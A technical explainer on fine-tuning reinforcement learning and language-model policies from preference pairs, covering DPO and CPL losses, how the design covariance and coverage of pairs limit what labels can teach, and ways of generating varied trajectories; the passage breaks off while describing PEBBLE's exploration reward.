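# Trajectory diversity in preference data for fine-tuning reinforcement learning policies

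## How a policy is fine-tuned from preference pairs

Preference fine-tuning methods adjust a trained system using judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. Few people could specify a good backflip in code, but almost anyone can watch two clips and pick the better attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) took less than an hour to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 such choices.

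Chatbot developers now use the same idea routinely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) holds that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among the many variants of one popular algorithm. The data are pairs of behaviours. Somebody has to generate the behaviours, decide which to compare, and decide which pairs to label, and each decision affects what the system learns.

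### The terms, on a humanoid and on a chatbot

A simulated humanoid, a jointed body in a physics simulator, has to learn to run. At each moment it is in some state (joint angles and speeds, torso height) and applies some action (a set of torques). Its *policy* is the rule, nearly always a neural network, that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one full run of the policy. Labellers rarely have the patience for whole trajectories, so researchers often show them a short stretch, called a *segment*, instead. The pose the humanoid starts from is the *context*.

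A trajectory's *behaviour policy* is the policy that generated it. This can be the policy being trained, an old checkpoint, or a controller built by someone else. The *reference policy* is the policy being trained as it was before preference training.

The same terms apply to a language model. The prompt is the context, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the response is the trajectory. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Many texts treat the whole response as one action, which doesn't change the arithmetic because the logarithm of the response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.

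### From a choice to a number

A *preference pair* is two trajectories or segments with a label for the better one. To learn from it, a method needs some link between labels and reward, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is a reward, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the *reward gap*. With a gap of 0, the labeller is equally likely to prefer A or B. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so preferences can only determine the differences between rewards.

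For segments, Christiano and colleagues took r to be the sum of the rewards at each step. They also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. This is sensible because the model would otherwise predict about one wrong label in 22,000 when the two segments' values of r differ by 10, and no human labeller is that reliable.

### The reward-model route

The older way to use the pairs has two stages. First, researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the labels. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the reward model's score. This loss is 0.69 when the model scores both equally and falls to 0.05 when the winner leads by 3. Then researchers run ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model in place of the missing reward. The policy acts, the reward model scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more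 likely.

When the policy already has skills worth keeping, the second stage needs a leash. The standard one is a KL penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The KL divergence here is the average, over trajectories sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each trajectory's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. Moving further away is risky because the reward model is only a fit to the labelled pairs, and a policy far enough from the reference can find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

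Christiano and colleagues started from random policies, so they had no learned behavior to preserve. With 700 human labels, each comparing two clips of one to two seconds, their method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks.

### Training the policy directly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. Both Lambert and Zeng and colleagues derive it from the KL-penalised objective above, whose best solution has a known form: take the reference policy's probability for a trajectory, multiply by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that round and the reward becomes

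r = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the context.

Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for two trajectories from the same context cancels the awkward last term. The result contains only the policy and the reference policy, so ordinary gradient descent on the pairs is enough to train the policy.

For a humanoid, a trajectory's probability also includes the physics, meaning the chance that each action leads to the next state. The physics is the same under both policies and drops out of the ratio, which leaves a sum over steps:

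DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ Σ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) over the winner − Σ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) over the loser ] )

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, and π_ref is the reference policy. Before training, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the winner's sum to +5 and the loser's to −5. The sigmoid is now 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The weight on the pair's gradient has also fallen, from 0.50 to 0.27, and it keeps falling as the gap between the two sums widens.

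The derivation assumes that the policy can choose whole trajectories. This is true for text generation and deterministic simulators, but not for environments with random physics, because the policy cannot control the random outcomes of its actions.

Some versions drop the reference policy and compare raw log-probabilities. This saves the memory a second network would need, but it also changes the weight each pair starts with. If the humanoid's policy already gives running a log-probability 50 units higher than falling, then at β = 0.1 a pair that prefers running to falling starts with a weight of 0.007 and contributes almost nothing. Under DPO the same pair starts at 0.50, because DPO measures change from the reference policy. The reference-free form also has no term that keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

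Length also becomes a problem, because a longer response's probability is a product of more factors and so tends to be lower. SimPO, a common reference-free variant, therefore averages the log-probabilities instead of summing them. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which trains agents that operate websites, gives both a DPO and a SimPO loss. It averages over turns in both, adds a margin of 0.5 to the SimPO loss, and resets the DPO reference to the latest policy before every update. This reset limits each update without tying the policy to its starting point.

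Summing over steps inside a single sigmoid means that only the totals matter, so a run with one bad stumble can still win if its other steps score well enough. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for robot policies, instead turns one trajectory label into a separate comparison at every time step, assuming that each step of the better trajectory probably beats the matching step of the worse one. That assumption seems fair when a clean run is compared with one that falls early, but if two decent runs differ only in the last second, most of the comparisons would be noise.

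### Versions built for control

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) addresses a problem with applying the Bradley–Terry model to summed rewards. If the humanoid earns a reward only at the finish line, a clip of it running towards the line and a clip of it running away have equal reward when both end short of the line. The model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, though any person would favour the first. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that people judge regret, meaning how much worse the actions were than the best ones available.

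In a version of reinforcement learning that also pays the policy for keeping its actions random, negative regret at a step equals a constant α times the log-probability of the action under the best policy. Substituting the policy under training for the best one gives

CPL loss = −log sigmoid( α × [ Σ γ^t log π(a|s) over the winner − Σ γ^t log π(a|s) over the loser ] )

where γ discounts later steps. This is a reference-free loss. No context term is left to cancel, so the two segments can start anywhere, which suits robot data, where exact repeats of a state are rare. If people's preferences are instead relative to a reference distribution, the same argument yields the sum of log-ratios in the DPO loss above, this time without the assumption that the policy controls the physics.

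CPL beat the earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when it had 20,000 segments and used state readings. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time. When CPL used camera images instead, it performed about as well as the strongest competing method, which learned a reward first.

*PREFINE* (2026), by Verma, Kulur and colleagues, is a more recent adaptation of DPO to control. It takes a policy that earns high reward unsafely and fine-tunes it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. Each trajectory is labelled as a whole, but the loss compares actions at individual states rather than pairs of recorded trajectories. At each state in a safe trajectory, the recorded action is preferred to one sampled from the current policy. In an unsafe trajectory, the sampled action is preferred. An extra term rewards imitation of the safe data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated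 running robot, the normalised safety cost fell from 8.01 to 0.15 (below 1 counts as safe), while normalised reward fell from 0.99 to 0.86.

Without the imitation term, the return collapsed within 10,000 training steps. One likely reason is label noise, since an action drawn from the current policy is often no worse than the recorded safe one. Verma and colleagues counted mismatched labels in about 70% of HalfCheetah comparisons early in training and 62% later.

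### Who labels, and when

A *synthetic preference* is a label from a known reward function, a learned reward model or an AI judge. The robot-arm and HalfCheetah results above rest on synthetic labels, which are cheap and consistent. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as useful and equally as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the robotics task. The exception was the four-legged Ant, where human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright robot. The task's own reward function also had a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less than the human judgements. For language models, Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO-style training are now synthetic, with a strong model judging the outputs of others. Such judges have biases, including a preference for long answers.

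Preference data can be collected before training and kept fixed, or collected during training. In the second case, the policy being trained keeps generating new trajectories, called *on-policy data*, which are labeled as the policy changes. CPL and PREFINE use fixed data, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training and found that using only labels collected at the start worked poorly.

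### Three things that can vary

People may call a preference dataset diverse for any of three reasons. The contexts can vary, as when a humanoid starts upright, crouched or already leaning, or a chatbot gets prompts about tax and about poetry. The trajectories within one context can vary, so that from the same upright start the humanoid sprints, jogs, shuffles, hops or falls over. The contrast between the two trajectories in a pair can also vary, so that some pairs compare a sprint with a jog, others a long stride with a short one, and others an upright posture with a stooped one.

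A dataset can be diverse in the other two ways and still have little variety in its contrasts. Five trajectories from one starting state allow ten different pairs, but a dataset builder who always pairs the best with the worst will use only one.

Hejna and colleagues have some evidence that how segments are paired matters. CPL did better with 2,500 segments compared in every possible pair than with 20,000 segments that each appeared in one comparison, although the smaller set covered fewer states and actions. The smaller set also provided about three million comparisons, while the larger set provided 10,000, so the improvement may come from the variety of the contrasts, their number, or both.

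Suppose the humanoid's preference data consists of 100 correctly labelled pairs, and in every pair the winner runs and the loser falls. The starting poses all differ, and no two falls look alike. The policy can learn from these pairs that running is better than falling, but none of them compares one way of running with another.

A reward model that scores only torso height would rank all 100 pairs correctly, and so would one that scores only forward speed. The first would give a humanoid that stands still a high score and the second would give it a low one, and no pair in the set shows which score is right.

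Direct training has the same gap. Hejna and colleagues show this with a single state and three actions, where the data compare only the first two. If the actions are run, fall and stand, a policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 has exactly the same loss as one with 0.09, 0.001 and 0.909, because both are 90 times as likely to run as to fall. Yet the second policy stands still about nine-tenths of the time. Including a reference policy in the loss does not help, since the loss still depends only on the ratio between the two compared actions. CPL addresses this with an adjustment that favours actions found in the dataset. The adjustment would count against standing here, but it cannot determine whether sprinting is better than jogging. Another 100 pairs comparing running with falling, from 100 new starting poses, would not show that either.

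## What a set of pairs can and cannot teach

The 100 labeled pairs of running against falling carry almost no information. If we simplify by assuming that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, we can use simple algebra to calculate how little information they carry and how many labels a better mix would save.

Score each humanoid trajectory on how upright the robot stays, how fast it moves and how little energy it uses. Call the list of scores φ and the three unknown weights θ. The reward is θ·φ, meaning each weight times its score, added up. For trajectories A and B, the reward gap is

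r(A) − r(B) = θ·g, where g = φ(A) − φ(B).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a label depends on the two trajectories only through θ·g, where θ is the vector of feature weights and g is the difference between the trajectories' feature vectors. Labeling two pairs with the same g is therefore equivalent to labeling one pair twice, however different the pairs look. If both trajectories score the same on a feature, that entry of g is 0 and the label gives no information about the feature's weight.

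Suppose a clean run scores one unit higher than a fall on both uprightness and speed, and uses the same energy. Then g = (1, 1, 0), and all 100 labels constrain only the sum of the first two weights. The torso-height reward model from before, with weights (1, 0, 0), fits them exactly as well as the forward-speed model, with weights (0, 1, 0). Distinguishing the two models requires a pair with a different g, such as standing still versus a stumbling dash, where g = (1, −1, 0).

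The *design covariance matrix* summarises a whole set of pairs:

Σ = the average of g gᵀ over the pairs,

where gᵀ is g written as a row, so that g gᵀ is a 3 × 3 table of products. For any direction v in feature space, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·g)², which measures how much the pairs differ along v. In the running-and-falling set it is 0 along (1, −1, 0) and 0 along (0, 0, 1). Another thousand pairs of the same kind would leave both zeros in place.

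### What repetition costs

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, proved that this matrix governs how good a policy DPO can produce from n labelled pairs. They measure the policy's shortfall, which is how far it falls below the best possible policy on the KL-penalised objective. Once n is large enough, then with high probability

shortfall ≤ (C / n) × tr(I Σ†).

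There is also a floor. No other way of turning the same pairs into a policy of the same form, DPO or not, can bring the average shortfall below

(β / 2n) × the average of tr(I Σ†).

The floor averages over a range of possible true weights, because a method that guessed the right weights by luck could beat any floor set for a single problem.

C is a constant that depends on the theorem's assumptions and on the required probability. tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ† is the pseudoinverse of Σ, which inverts Σ along the directions in which the pairs differ and is zero along the others. I is the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy's behaviour changes when its weights change. If the policy's scores are linear in the features, I is the covariance of the features across the trajectories that the best policy generates. DPO's difference vector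 is then β times the feature difference, and the examples here set β to 1.

Let each pair differ in only one feature, by one unit, and let I be the identity matrix, so that errors in all three weights matter equally. Σ is then diagonal, its entries are the features' shares of the pairs, and the trace is the sum of 1/share. A set with 98% upright pairs, 1% speed pairs and 1% energy pairs has a trace of 1/0.98 + 1/0.01 + 1/0.01, or about 201, compared with 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for equal shares.

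| Shares (upright / speed / energy) | Trace | Labels needed, relative to equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 1 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 21 | 2.4 |
| 94 / 3 / 3 | 68 | 7.5 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 201 | 22 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | – | no number is enough |

Moderate imbalance does little harm, since a set with half its labels on one feature loses only a tenth of its efficiency. The loss grows sharply when a feature almost disappears, but for the same reason a few labels can repair much of it. Moving four labels in every hundred from upright pairs to the other two kinds reduces the trace from 201 to 68.

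The theorem doesn't apply to the last row, because it requires the pairs to differ at least a little in every direction that matters. The formula still gives a trace of 1, which looks like the best score in the table, because the pseudoinverse of a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0 and 0 is the same matrix. Anyone who computes the trace for a real dataset should check for zeros first. In their chatbot experiment, Han and colleagues add 0.001 to each diagonal entry before inverting, which would turn the misleading 1 into about 2,001.

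Equal shares are best here only because I is the identity. Suppose the best policy never wobbles, so that uprightness barely varies among its trajectories and has an entry of 0.01 in I. With one-feature pairs, the best share for each feature is proportional to the square root of its entry, or about 5% upright pairs and 48% for each of the others. The trace is then 4.4, compared with 6.0 for equal shares. Variety in the pairs therefore improves the bound only to the extent that it lies along directions in which the policy's behaviour depends on the answer.

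### Why the bound holds, and when

The proof first relates policy quality to errors in the weights. The trained policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from the best policy. This shortfall is bowl-shaped around the best policy, so it is at most a constant times eᵀ I e, where e is the error in DPO's estimate of the weights. It is also at least β times the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies, another measure of the distance between probability distributions.

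Each label is a random binary outcome with variance at most 1/4, and its noise shifts the estimate along that pair's g. The expected squared error along a direction v shrinks roughly as 1 / (n × vᵀΣv), so it is smaller in directions where the pairs differ more. Summing these errors with the weights in I bounds the total error at roughly tr(I Σ†) / n.

Han and colleagues derive the lower bound from the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the classical limit on how precisely any estimator can determine a parameter from noisy data. The same trace appears in this lower bound as in the upper bound, so it is a sensible target when choosing pairs.

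The theorem assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy, that the scores are bounded and smooth, and that the DPO loss has a single lowest point. Han and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds exactly for a large language model.

Boundedness matters because a label carries less information as the reward gap grows. The information in a label is g gᵀ times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. This factor is 0.25 for an even match, 0.045 at a reward gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The trace leaves this factor out, and the constant C absorbs it. So the table above, if anything, overstates how informative the running-and-falling set is, because its repeated labels are also nearly certain in advance.

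Two assumptions concern the data. *Feature separation* requires that, for every context and every unit direction v that comparisons can reveal, the candidate pool contains two trajectories whose features differ along v by at least some fixed amount Δ > 0. This rules out a pool of near-duplicates. If all eight responses to a prompt are paraphrases of one another, every possible g is close to zero, and no choice of pairs can help.

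Taken literally, this condition is severe, though Han and colleagues call it mild. Eight responses have only seven independent differences between them, while a language model represents each response with a thousand numbers or more, so every prompt leaves most directions unseparated. The proof uses the condition to show that I, an average over prompts, has no zero directions. For that, it would probably be enough to separate each direction at some prompt in the dataset rather than at every prompt.

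*Design coverage* concerns which pairs get labels, and requires vᵀΣv to be above some fixed μ > 0 in every direction that comparisons can reveal. A varied pool can satisfy feature separation and still fail this condition if the dataset builder keeps picking the same contrast from it. When every trajectory has its own separate score and no shared features, the condition requires all trajectories from one context to be linked, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. If labellers compare a sprint with a jog and a stumble with a fall, but never compare across those pairs, the labels can't place the jog above the stumble. The number of labels at which the floor starts to apply grows at least in proportion to 1/μ, so the factor of 22 describes large datasets rather than the first few dozen labels.

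### Choosing pairs by the trace

The bound suggests generating a large pool, computing g for every possible pair, and labelling the pairs that minimise the trace. But I depends on the best policy, which is not yet known. Han and colleagues show that the reference policy can be used in its place. If the two policies are close enough, the resulting choice is within a constant factor of the ideal one, and the factor tends to 1 as they get closer. A team can therefore pick all its pairs in one batch before labelling starts.

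The first tests used synthetic problems that satisfy the theory's assumptions. In the simplest problem, a policy is a probability distribution over a list of items, the reference policy strongly favours a few of them, and the true rewards lie close together. The reference-based design did almost as well as the ideal one. Choosing pairs uniformly was less efficient but improved with more labels.

Sampling both members of each pair from the reference policy worked worst, and it hardly improved as the budget grew. In a second problem, where rewards and policies were linear in features of the prompt and the response, it again did poorly and its results varied more. This is troubling because preference datasets are usually built by sampling two responses from the reference policy and labelling them. The method repeatedly compares the items that the policy picks most often. An item that the policy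 seldom picks may get only one or two comparisons, and if it wins them, nothing in the labels keeps its estimated reward from being too high. The synthetic reference policies were deliberately lopsided, though, and the problem should be smaller with a less concentrated policy.

Han and colleagues also compared their design with two other selection methods on the linear problem, using 200 prompts with 16 candidate responses each. Their design had the smallest shortfall at every budget. Its margin was 4% to 44% over Dope, which picks pairs to learn an accurate ranking, and 58% to 61% over ActiveDPO, which picks pairs using the model's own reward estimates. But ActiveDPO is meant to choose pairs in rounds, learning from each round's labels, and here it had to choose them all in one batch. The comparison with Dope is fairer, and the advantage there was sometimes small.

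The theory is only approximate for real language models. In the IMDb experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, on film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. φ was the network's internal representation of the last token. Each training run used 175 labels. In one version, the team generated two responses for each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 prompts to label. In the other, they generated eight responses for each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The chosen pairs gave policies with a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy in both versions, over 30 independent runs of the first and 80 of the second.

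The last experiment used Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot responses, some about helpfulness and some about harmlessness. The pairs were already collected and labeled, so the method could only choose which to keep. Pythia-2.8B, another small model, was trained on either 80,400 or 96,480 of them. GPT-4.1 then compared its answers to 500 test prompts with the human-preferred answers in the dataset. Policies trained on the pairs the method selected had higher win rates at both dataset sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

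The baselines in these two experiments are weak. On IMDb, the competing rule took the first 175 prompts, or the first two responses to each prompt. On Anthropic-HH, it took the first n comparisons in the pool. Beating these arbitrary choices is some evidence for the trace, but neither experiment compares it with another deliberate selection method. If the Anthropic-HH file keeps its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate blocks, the first half is also not a fair sample of the whole, and some of the gain could come from drawing on every block. A win rate from 500 prompts also has a standard error of about two percentage points. The synthetic results are therefore better evidence for the trace itself, and the language-model results mainly suggest that it still works with rough approximations.

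### Coverage

The trace asks for differences in every direction that affects the policy. A weaker demand is often enough: the data should include what a good policy would do. Theorists call this coverage and measure it with a *concentrability coefficient*. The strict version compares whole trajectories:

C_traj = the largest value, over all trajectories, of (probability under the target policy) / (probability in the data).

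The target is the policy that training is meant to match, usually the best one. A value of 1 means the data look just like the target's behaviour. A value of 50 means some trajectory is 50 times rarer in the data than under the target. The value is infinite if the target does something that never appears in the data. The looser version, C_step, is again the largest such ratio, but for a single action in a single state at a given time step.

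*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses a coefficient designed for pairs. For each reward function under consideration, it divides the average error on the reward gap between target and reference trajectories by the root-mean-square error on the gaps in the dataset. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It is large when a reward function can fit the labelled pairs and still be badly wrong about the target, as the torso-height model is about sprinting. It is never more than the square root of C_traj when the reference trajectories come from the same source as one side of the pairs, and it can be far smaller if the possible reward functions are simple.

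Their algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these functions, measured relative to the reference trajectories because pairs only provide information about differences in reward. The chosen policy can perform nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover, even if the data cover little else. The number of labels the algorithm needs grows with the square of the coefficient.

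For linear rewards, that coefficient is at most √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), where d is the average feature difference between target and reference trajectories and Σ is the same matrix as before. If the target differs from the reference by one unit of speed, the squared bound is 100 for the 98/1/1 set and 3 for equal shares. If the target differs only in uprightness, the lopsided set does better, at 1.02 against 3, so a homogeneous dataset works well when uprightness is all the policy needs to learn.

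Preferences over whole trajectories can fail to show which behaviour is rewarded, even when the data cover every individual choice well. Suppose a humanoid can go fast or slow in each half of a run, and the data come from two behaviour policies, one that starts fast and finishes slow and one that does the reverse. Going fast appears in half the data at each stage, so C_step equals 2. But every run contains one fast half and one slow half, so if both halves count equally, all runs earn the same total reward and each label is equally likely to favour either run. The same would be true if slowness were rewarded instead of speed, so no number of these labels can show whether going fast in both halves is the best run or the worst.

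Zhan and colleagues proved the general result that, even when the reward is a sum over steps, some problems with good per-step coverage have a shortfall that never drops below a fixed amount, however many pairs the learner gets. Trajectory-level coverage avoids this, but it can be exponentially harder to obtain. In cases they construct, C_step is C and C_traj is C to the power H, where H is the number of steps. With C = 2 and H = 20, C_step is 2 and C_traj is roughly a million.

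*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes that lower bound to mean that preference learning always requires trajectory-level coverage, and so assumes it. But Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that per-step coverage is enough if rewards add up over steps and both trajectories in each pair come from a single behaviour policy that picks its actions from the current state alone.

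For example, suppose a single humanoid policy chooses fast or slow with equal probability for each half of a run. A quarter of its runs are fast-fast and a quarter are slow-slow, and labels on those two kinds of run show which is better. In general, a reward function's squared error on the target is at most H × C_step times its mean squared error on the recorded totals. For 20 steps and C_step = 2, this factor is 40 instead of a million. The number of labels needed for a given shortfall still grows with the fourth power of H. The bound also contains constants that depend on how close to certain the labels become, and these may be large when long trajectories differ widely in reward.

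The exception disappears when a trajectory's reward isn't the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, as in a proof. With success-or-failure labels, any learner may need twice as many trajectories for each extra step, even when C_step is at most 2. At 20 steps, their bound requires about 260,000 trajectories before the expected shortfall can drop below one-eighth. Preferences wouldn't obviously help, because the label for a comparison between two failures is also random.

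Requiring only per-step coverage helps little with text, because a language model's state includes all the text so far. Covering the last token in its state means covering the whole response, so C_step is as large as C_traj. The reward must be what makes preference learning feasible for language models, since responses share features and labels on some responses carry over to others that nobody sampled. This is a reason to care more about variety in features and contrasts than about the number of different responses.

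### Accurate models and good policies

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the most varied data were not the best data. The learner has recorded trajectories and can ask for preferences, but can't try anything out in the real environment.

Sim-OPRL learns a simulator of the environment from the recordings. It trains several reward models on different resamples of the labels collected so far, and for each one finds the policy that does best in the simulator. It then runs these policies in the simulator and requests a label for the two trajectories on which the reward models disagree most. A penalty keeps the policies out of regions where the simulator is unreliable. The comparison methods take their pairs straight from the recordings, either at random or by picking the pair with the most disagreement.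 All labels are synthetic, computed from the known reward.

In the smallest test environment, which has five states and three-step episodes, every recorded trajectory passes through one state with a negative reward. No recorded pair contrasts visiting that state with avoiding it. The state largely cancels out of g, so learning its reward from recorded pairs takes many labels. To get within 20 points of the best return, on a scale of 100, random pairs required 32 labels and disagreement-based pairs required 30. Sim-OPRL required 4, because it could compare a path through the bad state with a path around it. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Sim-OPRL required 225 labels, compared with 642 for disagreement-based pairs.

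Pace and colleagues then varied the behaviour policy in the small environment from optimal to very poor, and measured the accuracy of the learned simulator and reward model after ten labels. Both were least accurate at the extremes. Fully optimal data were useless for learning either one because every trajectory was the same sequence of states and actions. Accuracy peaked in the middle, where the data were most diverse.

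The policies didn't follow the same pattern. The learner needed the fewest labels when the data were close to optimal but not fully optimal. This is probably because accuracy was measured on random pairs of trajectories and on every possible transition, most of which a good policy would never encounter. A reward model can be excellent at ranking many kinds of bad trajectories but mediocre at telling a good trajectory from a slightly better one, which is the only skill that matters once the policy is decent.

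They found the same tendency on HalfCheetah, with three standard collections of recorded runs:

| Recorded data | Labels to get within 20 points (random pairs) | Labels to get within 20 points (Sim-OPRL) | Return after 30 labels (random pairs) | Return after 30 labels (Sim-OPRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 108 | 50 | 17 | 49 |
| Medium policy | 63 | 36 | 43 | 69 |
| Medium and expert policies | 47 | 30 | 57 | 80 |

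These figures don't isolate the effect of the preference data, because the random policy's recordings also produce a worse simulator, which Pace and colleagues blame for the lower returns. The best collection combines runs from a half-trained policy with runs from a fully trained one, so it isn't narrow.

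## Generating trajectories that differ

The HalfCheetah recordings already existed, but most dataset builders have to generate their own trajectories. Context is the easiest thing to vary. A simulator can start the humanoid in any pose, and a chatbot team can collect thousands of prompts. Varying the context helps a policy learn where a preference applies, but it doesn't teach the policy new preferences.

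In one experiment from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. Each training set used a single food category, so every question in a set might show four fruits and one other food. Although the questions differed, the model could answer all of them by choosing whatever wasn't a fruit. On other categories, it often did no better than random guessing (20% accuracy).

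### Adding randomness to one policy

A team can get different trajectories from the same context by making the policy more random. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the sampler picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the *temperature*. If one token scores 2 points above another, it is 7.4 times as likely at T = 1 but 2.7 times as likely at T = 2.

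Raising the temperature takes no extra work, but it adds randomness one token at a time, and a response can change nearly all of its wording without changing its advice. At very high temperatures, the text becomes incoherent, and annotators end up comparing sense with nonsense, much like comparing a trajectory of running with one of falling.

In robotics, researchers can vary trajectories by overriding some of the policy's actions. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) took an expert policy for each task and, with probability ε at each step, replaced its action with a random one. They used six values of ε from 0 to 1, so the trajectories ranged from expert runs to entirely random ones.

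Adding noise to a single trained policy produces different trajectories, and average performance falls as the noise level ε rises. The noise level can therefore be used to label preferences. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, added noise to it, and automatically labeled the less noisy of two runs as better. They ran the noisy policy in a learned simulator rather than on a real robot.

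The weakness of this noise is that it is independent at each step, so it usually produces a shaky version of the same behaviour. With ε = 0.2, about 89% of ten-step stretches contain at least one random action, which can make a sprinting policy sprint badly but is unlikely to make it start hopping.

### Using several policies

Checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, also cover a range of skill. They need no extra training if someone is training the policy anyway. A half-trained policy can also make consistent mistakes, such as always leaning to one side, which independent noise rarely produces. But Tien and colleagues found that noisy data worked as well as checkpoint data or better on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch a target.

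Training several policies from different random seeds sounds like a way to get different behaviours, but the policies often converge on the same one. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, ran into this with simulated robot hands. They wanted people to choose the more human-like of two runs, which requires several ways of doing the same task. They therefore trained the policies for each task one after another and added a *diversity loss*:

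l_d(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ_i E[ −1 / (1 + log π_i(a|s)) ]

S is the set of policies already trained, π_i is one of them, and the expectation E is over actions a sampled from the new policy. The term inside the brackets is 1 if π_i gives the new policy's action a log-probability of −2, and 0.1 if the log-probability is −11. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the new policy towards actions that the earlier ones rarely take, while the task reward keeps it doing the task.

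The loss in this formula is infinite at a log-probability of −1 and hugely negative just above it, so an optimiser could get stuck just above −1. Log-probabilities can easily be that high for continuous actions, because they are logarithms of probability densities.

Ding and colleagues compared their loss with ordinary training and with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its own actions random. They trained ten policies per method on each of three tasks, and measured diversity as the average distance between the policies' trajectories.

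| Task | Success: no bonus | Success: entropy | Success: diversity loss | Diversity: no bonus | Diversity: entropy | Diversity: diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over an object | 85% | 77% | 85% | 53.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Open a pen | 75% | 70% | 89% | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| Throw and catch | 76% | 65% | 81% | 53.8 | 54.7 | 57.3 |

The diversity loss produced the most varied trajectories on every task, but the gains over ordinary training were modest, at 11%, 1% and 7%. The entropy bonus did worse, probably because it makes each policy's actions noisier without pushing the policies to differ from one another. The differences in success between methods are hard to interpret because success rates within each method had standard deviations of 23 to 39 percentage points. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the extra diversity produced a better reward model. It may not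 have, since trajectories can be far apart in ways that don't matter to labellers.

The method requires a lot of training. The full project trained ten policies for each of 20 tasks, at 20,000 episodes per policy. The team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 episodes, kept only those that could complete the task, and recorded five runs from each. This gave about 12,300 trajectories, compared with 20,000 if every checkpoint had passed. The filter is useful because it removes most comparisons between success and failure, so the labels mostly reflect preferences about style.

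After four rounds of 1,000 labels each, the labellers preferred the fine-tuned policies in 36% of comparisons and the originals in 13%, and were unsure about the rest. Average success on the training tasks fell from 55% to 47%.

The approach failed completely on one task, swinging a cup. A diversity loss only spreads policies across behaviours that reinforcement learning can find, and none of the varied policies moved in a human-like way, so no pair contained the behaviour labellers were supposed to prefer.

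### Exploration and planning

A policy that starts from nothing has a more basic problem. It twitches at random, and nobody can sensibly choose between two clips of twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, addressed this by letting the policy explore for 10,000 steps before asking for any labels. During this phase its reward is

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among the states visited so far. The reward is high when the policy reaches a state unlike its earlier ones.

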